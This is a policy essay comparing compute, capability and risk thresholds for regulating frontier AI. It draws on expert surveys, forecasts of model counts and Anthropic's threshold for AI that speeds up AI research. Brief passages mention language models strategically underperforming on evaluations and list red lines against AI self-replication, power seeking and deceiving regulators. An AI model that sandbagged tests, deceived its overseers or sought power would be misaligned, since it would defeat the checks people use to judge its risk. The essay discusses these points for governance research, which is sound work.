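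Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing so fast that the existing thresholds are likely to fail. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower figure. Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects appear far below either threshold.

Much of her evidence concerns small models that had caught up with large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

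Parameter counts overstate the gap in compute between the two models, though, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. Epoch AI gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B, while the formula above gives about 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, which was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. The example still supports Hooker, but much less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. Both models also used less than 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about models near the legal thresholds.

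Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, and the company's primer makes a similar case. Heim and Koessler accept some of this argument, but they write that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and doesn't accurately represent the laws that contain them. They want to use compute only as a first filter, for which a crude proxy may be good enough. They also note that the AI Act lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and lets the European Commission designate models on other grounds. They expected any change in the relationship between compute and risk to be gradual.

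The two papers' positions are closer than their tone suggests. Hooker would keep compute as one measure in an index of several, and would have regulators examine roughly the top 5 to 10% of models on that index each year. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to revise the numbers and bring in other measures. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast the relationship between compute and risk is changing and whether regulators can keep up. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a clear lack of consensus, with some researchers favouring well-designed compute thresholds, some opposing them, and others favouring them only if regulators combine compute with closer proxies.

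### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Fourteen participants thought compute thresholds would soon be outdated, and improvements in algorithmic efficiency are a strong argument for their view. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models can be trained without reaching a fixed threshold.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model had been falling by a factor of about four each year, through better algorithms and hardware combined. Only the algorithms matter for a compute threshold, because cheaper chips still have to perform the same number of operations. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year. Algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 2.9, which is roughly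 how much the compute needed to train such a model had been falling each year.

Suppose a certain level of ability took 10^26 FLOP in July 2024. It would take about 3.5 × 10^25 a year later, about 1.2 × 10^25 after two years, and 10^25 by the autumn of 2026. A model that only just reached the EU threshold then would be as capable as one that had just reached the US threshold in July 2024. The rate is an average and may be quite different for particular dangerous abilities, but the threshold would become outdated within a decade even if progress were much slower.

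Heim and Koessler accept that regulators may need to lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but they also list reasons to raise it. Testing may show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, and society may get better at dealing with models of a given ability. Efficiency gains also allow smaller companies to build capable models, so a threshold lowered to keep up will cover more and more of them. Lowering the threshold to hold risk constant therefore makes the rule more expensive, while raising it to reduce that expense allows more risk.

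Regulators could instead measure effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as those behind a reference model, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler advise against this for regulation, at least for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use for the comparison, and outsiders would need proprietary information to check the result. Companies can use it more easily for internal policies.

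Better data has much the same effect as better algorithms. Schuett and colleagues report that six participants emphasised data quality, and quote a comment about improving performance by removing duplicates and pruning. By the formula above, a developer who can discard half the training tokens without making the model worse halves its training compute. Heim and Koessler leave data quality out of the threshold because it has many dimensions and is hard to express as a number. This is a good reason not to measure it, but better data still weakens the link between compute and capability.

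Smaller models trained on the output of larger ones are harder to deal with, because they can pick up much of the larger model's ability while their own training compute stays low. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that regulators would probably have noticed the large model, but scrutiny of that model does little about the small one, which may belong to a different company. The AI Act's broader count helps a bit because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Heim and Koessler's count, which covers only pre-training, would leave that out.

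Participants also objected that compute thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law. Experts in the survey agreed that this is true of thresholds in general (M = 1.20), but the survey had no separate statement about compute. Heim and Koessler think compute is relatively safe from this problem because, with a given algorithm, using less compute produces a worse model, whereas a company could tune a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability. Where the rules are vague about what to count, companies may still organise or report their training so that the total stays below the threshold. Hooker proposes a precise, standard definition to address this.

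Heim and Koessler's reply is fairly convincing about deliberate gaming but less so about the broader problem. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve models without larger training runs, and each method they find makes the threshold a worse guide to capability, whether or not they meant to evade it.

### Models below the line

Only four participants expressed concern about reduced oversight of models below a compute threshold. According to one comment in Schuett and colleagues, a threshold set too low would subject too many models to scrutiny, while one set too high would be "decorative". Hooker uses the same word in a very similar passage, so this comment, like the one about crude proxies, probably adds little to the existing literature.

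Heim and Koessler answer that most rules for AI shouldn't depend on training compute. Under the AI Act, for example, the rules on AI in hiring depend on how an employer uses a system, and every developer of a general-purpose model has copyright duties. A compute threshold only adds duties for models that might cause harm on a very large scale, so concern about biased hiring software is little reason to lower it.

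Training compute tracks risk less well for specialised models that could cause serious harm with little compute. Biological AI tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. The US executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a compute threshold made sense in biology. Data quality matters more there, and little research had examined whether scaling laws hold.

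A single compute threshold can also treat general-purpose models unfairly. Hooker points out that a model needs extra compute for each additional language it covers. A multilingual model could therefore cross the threshold even if it is no more capable in any one language than a smaller English-only model.

### Computation after training

In September 2024, while the consultation was still open, OpenAI announced o1, a model that did better on difficult problems when it spent longer working on them. That extra work is part of inference, the computation a finished model performs, which training compute doesn't include.

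Hooker's paper and Heim and Koessler's had both already cited an estimate that improvements made outside the main training run could have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Hooker saw this as a serious gap in compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler thought a safety margin of about one order of magnitude might cover it, and doubted that such improvements would let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

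Ord suggests they can go considerably further. By his rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 10,000 times as much inference would therefore gain 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, orders of magnitude and perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. A regulator would count its training compute as a tenth of the EU's threshold, although it performed like a model well above both the EU and US thresholds.

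Ord's main caveat is that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference doesn't help. He adds that researchers were raising these plateaus quickly, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest on tasks where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think. The user has to pay for the extra inference every time, so a model that needs a lot of it is less useful to a thief than one with the same ability built in.

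Regulators can't simply add inference compute to training compute, because the total would then depend on how somebody uses the model. The same model might be below the threshold when it answers one customer's short question and above it when it works for another customer for a week. Ord considers a lower training threshold for models that developers have prepared to benefit from long inference, but thinks this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two years after o1, no existing training-compute regime attached any obligation to inference.

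When Ord wrote, reports suggested that scaling pre-training much beyond GPT-4 brought little benefit. Some developers still scaled it up. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, released in February 2025, about 20 times its estimate for GPT-4. Ord also describes a future in which developers use inference to produce better training data for ever larger models. Training compute would then grow again, and a threshold based on it would remain more meaningful.

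### How many models will cross the line?

The number of models above a fixed threshold was also growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this number, starting from about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. The forecast first projects that the total compute available for AI will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. It then assumes that 40% of this compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. Finally, it divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as between 2017 and 2023.

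Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar approach but starts from investment in the largest training run. The ranges below aren't directly comparable because Kumar and Manning give 90% confidence intervals and Epoch AI gives the results of a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
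| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Both forecasts draw on a database of notable models that omits many less prominent ones, so the true numbers could be higher. But the number subject to the AI Act could be lower than forecast, because some developers won't offer their models in Europe.

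The larger count means that a threshold designed to pick out a handful of exceptional models would no longer do so. It doesn't by itself mean that compute has stopped tracking risk, since all 165 models might deserve attention. Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which catches models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of new models it caught stayed at about 14 to 16 a year, which would be much easier for a regulator to manage. But a model can drop out of a relative threshold because somebody else has trained a bigger one, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

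In Europe this had become a practical problem by the spring of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The Commission can change the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged it to, but it hadn't committed to doing so.

### Capable models with less compute

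The most direct evidence that capability no longer closely tracks training compute is from December 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports his remarks. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes post-training, so it isn't low because reinforcement learning was left out.

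In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and expected more advanced models to use more. More than two years later, Anthropic was releasing far more capable models whose training compute was still in that range. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also expected progress to speed up as AI takes on more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. This supports Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk was changing rapidly, and is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's expectation that it would change slowly.

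McCandlish's figures don't show that compute has become irrelevant. They cover only one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and he said that compute remains an important foundation of AI development. Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for leading models could be right for other developers, or for the largest Claude models. But if two developers can reach similar levels of ability with very different amounts of compute, a single compute threshold will treat them very differently.

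According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June 2026, it had recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

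Forecasts of model counts, by contrast, are a reason to raise the threshold. If the Commission raised its own threshold to 10^26 FLOP to keep the number of models manageable, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it.

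## What would a threshold based on capabilities look like?

A regulator concerned about what the Claude models of 2026 can do could test them directly and ignore how much compute was used to train them. Nineteen participants in the consultation suggested thresholds based on capabilities, more than suggested any other alternative to compute. Schuett and colleagues found similar support among the experts, who agreed that some thresholds should combine capabilities with safeguards (M = 1.13) but were close to neutral on training compute (M = 0.28).

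An ability is much harder to define than a number of operations, so these thresholds take more work to build. Each one needs a threat model, an ability that would make the threat real, a test for that ability, and safeguards for models that have it.

A threat model describes how harm could come about, including who would cause it, what they would need, and what currently stops them. For example, a small group might want to make a dangerous pathogen. Its members can find the published research and buy the equipment, but their experiments keep failing and they don't know why. The concerning capability in this case is giving an amateur the troubleshooting advice that an experienced virologist could give. The developer needs to test the model's advice, set a score that counts as crossing the threshold, and decide how to protect a model that reaches it.

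The experts agreed that threat models should inform capability thresholds (M = 1.05). Without a threat model, a developer can easily test whatever is cheapest to test. A multiple-choice virology exam costs little to run, but a high score matters only if book knowledge is what would-be attackers lack.

### Uplift studies

A human uplift study comes closer to the pathogen threat model, because it measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give them the same task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the AI system.

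Suppose 5 of 50 volunteers succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it (invented figures). The uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of three. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose between these measures, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is also a factor of three but only 0.2 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point uplift runs from about 5 to 35 points, so the study couldn't show whether the model was above a 15-point threshold.

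Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, and the quality of the result depends on how well that task stands in for the real one. This may partly explain why the experts were less enthusiastic about uplift studies (M = 0.61) than about threat models. Uplift studies also measure how much a model helps a person, so they reveal little about a model that can do the whole job by itself.

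Uplift is hard to measure even for ordinary work. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without. The developers believed AI had made them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) reported on a follow-up with newer tools. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than in early 2025, but it called its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

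### A threshold in force: AI that speeds up AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold's terms in some detail.

The threat inside the company is that progress may become too fast for people to follow if AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic has warned investors that some of its own processes could become hard for any group of humans to understand and control.

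Anthropic recognises two ways of meeting the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. AI, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company's rate of progress can therefore meet the threshold even if no single model has a particular ability.

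To test for a doubling, Anthropic compares its current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The test isn't simply whether its researchers are twice as productive, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April after readers pointed out that the earlier wording was unclear. Gains in productivity and in the pace of progress can differ greatly, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

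Productivity gains are also easy to overstate. In a survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value. People may report large gains in speed partly because they now use AI to quickly do extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

The safeguards follow from the threat model. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. In the pathogen example, by contrast, the developer mainly has to stop outsiders from misusing or stealing the model.

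### Are the safeguards part of the threshold?

Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold by abilities and adequate safeguards together, while acknowledging that others define it by ability alone. The definition can determine whether a model has exceeded the threshold. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but its developer's safeguards prevent anyone from getting that help. The model hasn't exceeded a threshold that includes safeguards, but it has exceeded one based on ability alone, and its developer has responded properly.

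The choice of definition matters for any rule that requires companies to report when a model crosses a threshold. Under the combined definition, the developer of the well-protected model would have nothing to report, although the public would probably want to know that such a model exists. The ability-only definition would require a report, but readers might wrongly conclude that the model is unsafe.

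Some of the survey's statements make more sense under one definition than the other. One was that companies without adequate safeguards should pause "until the thresholds are no longer exceeded". Models rarely lose an ability, so such a pause might never end under the ability-only definition, whereas under the combined definition it ends once the safeguards are ready. But the experts also agreed that capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs additional safeguards (M = 1.21). That reads more naturally under the ability-only definition, where a model reaches the threshold first and the safeguards follow. The organisers gave all the respondents the combined definition at the start, but it seems unlikely that everyone kept to it through 98 statements.

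Anthropic has loosened the connection between capability thresholds and safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were pressing on, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current policy still has thresholds, but Anthropic presents the safeguards as its plans. It lists more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

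OpenAI kept a firmer link between capability levels and safeguards when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework sets two levels each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The experts had favoured this kind of structure, with several tiers (M = 0.90) and separate thresholds for different abilities (M = 1.06). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation.

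The companies' lists of dangers overlap heavily. At a session during the Paris summit in February 2025, participants noted that developers often set thresholds for cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the OECD's account of the session, participants also warned about groupthink. Some cautioned against holding cybercrime and autonomous AI to the same standard, because cybercrime is an established problem with plenty of evidence, while the risks from autonomous AI are newer.

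### Autonomy and red lines

Eleven participants in the consultation wanted thresholds based on autonomy, or how much a system can do without people. They recommended looking for particular dangerous abilities, such as replicating without human help or manipulating people as well as an expert could. Five participants suggested thresholds based on economic impact, especially the value AI adds by automating research and development. This is fairly close to the idea behind Anthropic's threshold, although economic value could rise for many reasons besides faster AI progress.

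Three participants described self-replication as a red line, an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable. It also appears among the five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
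- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
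- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

A red line removes the argument about which safeguards are adequate, but somebody still has to decide how much help with weapons is "substantial", probably with an uplift study, and how large a financial loss is "serious". The line on power seeking is also about conduct, even though Schuett and colleagues define red lines by capabilities. A tester can find out whether a model is able to do something by setting it a task, but finding out whether it would do so unprompted means watching it in many situations, including ones nobody thought to test.

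The line on self-improvement has a large exception for human approval and assistance. Anthropic's staff approve and direct the use of Claude in AI research, so this use doesn't cross the line as written, even if it doubles the pace of progress. The exception would become harder to apply if people kept approving the work but contributed less and less to it.

Two consultation participants came from organisations that later campaigned for red lines. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers were Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and The Future Society, for which Tereza Zoumpalova had co-written a report on red lines.

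### How far can anyone trust the tests?

The main objection to capability thresholds is that existing model evaluations are too limited. The experts agreed that these limitations make the thresholds difficult to set and evaluate (M = 1.21). Respondents from the private sector agreed much less strongly (M = 0.667) than the others (M = 1.455). People in industry may know better what the tests can do, or they may have more reason to defend them, but the private-sector group was probably too small to say much about why.

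If testers find a dangerous ability, the result is fairly conclusive, but if they don't find one, they may simply not have tried hard enough. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail. A tester who lets it try ten times, and can recognise a correct answer, has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of seeing it succeed at least once, if the attempts are independent.

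In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Its policy had also mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further scaling, but the evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish it, and Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It is therefore hard for a developer to prove that a current model is below a threshold, and harder to prove that its next model will be.

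Models may make this worse by strategically underperforming on evaluations. Schuett and colleagues cite research showing that language models can do this. The Beijing line on deception therefore matters more than its place at the end of the list might suggest, because a system that crossed it could make the tests for the other four lines useless.

Even with better tests, evaluators would still have to decide what to test for. The experts agreed that thresholds are hard to set because many risks have no agreed threat model and general-purpose systems have so many possible ones (M = 1.06). Schuett and colleagues add that much of the existing threat modelling isn't public, and that it is often unclear why a system past a given threshold would be dangerous. The experts also thought it unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which abilities (M = 1.13). They supported capability thresholds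 despite these doubts and their doubts about the tests.

One good reason to support capability thresholds anyway is that capabilities can be tested. Participants in the Paris session pointed out that a threshold is useful only if someone can assess a system against it. Developers can assess capabilities with model evaluations, and governments or other organisations can run their own. People can repeat, criticise and improve an imperfect test much more easily than an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

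This reply is more convincing for some abilities than others. An outsider can check the result of a laboratory task, but the effect of AI on a company's research is harder to isolate. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model didn't cross the research threshold then in force. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had already committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it thought they had crossed the threshold.

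The company's risk report from the same month relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim about automated research. The survey was too small and its questions weren't detailed enough, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In METR's experiment with software developers, for example, the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

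### November 2026: a threshold met in expectation

By the autumn, the disagreement was about whether the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that progress had still sped up by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

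METR read both versions and calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

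The second document METR published on 5 November was broader. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

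That interval includes two, so the measurement can't show whether the pace had doubled. Other reasonable choices in the analysis widen the range, giving estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

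The policy requires AI to be a substantial cause of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that's right, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its planned public share sale. Anthropic said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in the technical documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't think that model had met the threshold,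 though it was uncertain.

These statements are compatible, because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Including expectations is sensible because benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going when people built the models, not how fast it is going now. Anthropic had told investors on 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred. A company that waits for the scores to prove a doubling may be several months late with its safeguards.

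The drawback is that outsiders can no longer check the result. In the expert survey, the statement with the highest agreement was that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (M = 1.56). METR had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, which is the kind of evidence the determination depends on. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

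## Can a threshold be set on harm itself, or on how a system is used?

A risk threshold in the strict sense limits the probability and severity of harm directly, rather than through proxies such as training compute and capabilities. Schuett and colleagues counted 13 consultation participants who discussed such thresholds, and the experts agreed that some thresholds should take this form (M = 1.07).

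Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to a standard that Koessler and colleagues cite. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers can't check the rate by flying one. They have to calculate it from the failure rates of the parts.

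### Two limits and the range between them

The UK nuclear industry uses two limits for the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

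ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose an AI system falls between the two limits, and a monitoring tool would cost its developer $2 million a year and prevent $1 million of expected losses (invented figures). The tool would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the developer would probably have to buy it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the tool cost $100 million, the developer could refuse.

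The principle comes from the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974, and regulators in aerospace and shipping have since adopted it. It gives companies a reason to keep reducing risk after they meet the upper limit. Critics consider it vague and think it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

The experts supported each part of this scheme: a level above which risk is unacceptable (M = 1.25), a level below which it is broadly acceptable (M = 0.91), and ALARP in between (M = 0.90). Yet they were neutral on the statement that there should be two tiers of risk threshold, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks (M = 0.02). The wording may explain this, since they also wanted different thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (M = 1.22), and anyone who counted those separately would need more than two. Many respondents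 may also have had no firm view, as 23.6% chose the neutral answer and 9.3% chose "I don't know".

### What the limit has to specify

A probability means little until someone specifies which events it covers. The US aerospace industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total risk allowed is about the same, even though the new number is more than three times as large.

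A limit on harm also has to specify a period and an area. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour, and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but the limit would then not cover a biological weapon that took several years to develop. US nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, but a cyberattack that uses an AI system can hit a target anywhere. The limit also has to specify how directly AI must cause the harm. If it covers only direct effects, it includes a criminal's misuse of a model but not the harm to workers whom AI displaces.

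For dangers that exist without AI, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a system causes, known as marginal risk. They want that increase measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. But the increase depends on the starting point, which could be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models. If the starting point can also include models that developers expect from competitors, each developer can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to what it expects others to do.

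This problem has grown since 2024. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk but measure it from different baselines. A baseline that moves with each release is especially weak. Ten successive models could each add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster and stay within a limit of 0.1 points per release, but together add one percentage point.

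### Better founded but harder to evaluate

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds because they concern what society cares about. A capability threshold may target an ability that turns out to be harmless. Two capability thresholds may also allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing, whereas limits on expected deaths or economic damage can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. It also leaves the company free to find the cheapest effective safeguards.

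Their main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There is little data from past incidents, and the worst outcomes are rare or unprecedented. No single organisation has all the relevant information, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about possible attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

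Setting a threshold is also morally difficult, because somebody has to decide how to value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, which is a fair answer to anyone who hopes to avoid them by not setting a number.

They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then maps the ways AI could lead to the harm and works out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. These abilities become the capability thresholds, and the developer relies mainly on model evaluations when deciding whether to release a system. A risk estimate can also inform that decision directly, for example by triggering further tests or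 a notice to the board, but it shouldn't determine the decision alone.

An invented example shows why they are cautious. Suppose a regulator tolerates a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. Multiplying the probability by the damage gives an expected loss of $1 million per year. Experts estimate that a new model would raise the chance by between 0.01 and 1 percentage point, or $100,000 to $10 million of expected loss per year. The regulator's limit lies inside that range, so the estimate can't show whether the model exceeds the limit.

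Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 1 is about 0.5, five times the limit. The geometric mean, which people often use for ranges this wide, is 0.1, exactly the limit.

Using the risk threshold to set a capability threshold doesn't remove this uncertainty, because somebody still has to estimate how much risk a given ability would create. But they can make that estimate well before a release, publish it and let others criticise it. When money is at stake, the developer then has to answer only the simpler question of whether the model has the ability.

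A rough estimate can also be good enough. If the experts' range were 0.0001 to 0.01 percentage points, they would still disagree by a factor of 100, but the model would clearly be below the limit. Setting two limits helps too. The risk from any system that falls between them must be reduced, so nobody has to know exactly where it lies.

### What the experts made of this

The experts also agreed that the lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds challenging to set and evaluate (M = 1.23). But they only mildly supported Koessler and colleagues' main recommendation, that risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds (M = 0.56). They agreed much more strongly that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment (M = 1.22), which Koessler and colleagues had treated as an optional addition. The stronger agreement may partly reflect the weak word "inform", since few people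 would want a company to ignore a risk estimate altogether.

The survey also included a second version of the recommendation, which said that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, so that a system with the specified abilities would probably pose an unacceptable risk. The overall average was similar (M = 0.54), but private-sector respondents were neutral (M = −0.083) while the others were mildly in favour (M = 0.697). If the private-sector group had only 12 members, as the averages suggest, one person answering one point higher would have brought its average to zero.

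Respondents averaged 0.00 on whether unreliable estimates rule out a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold. They were much more united on a milder response, which is that the company should examine such a system further before deployment (M = 1.49).

### Where would the number come from?

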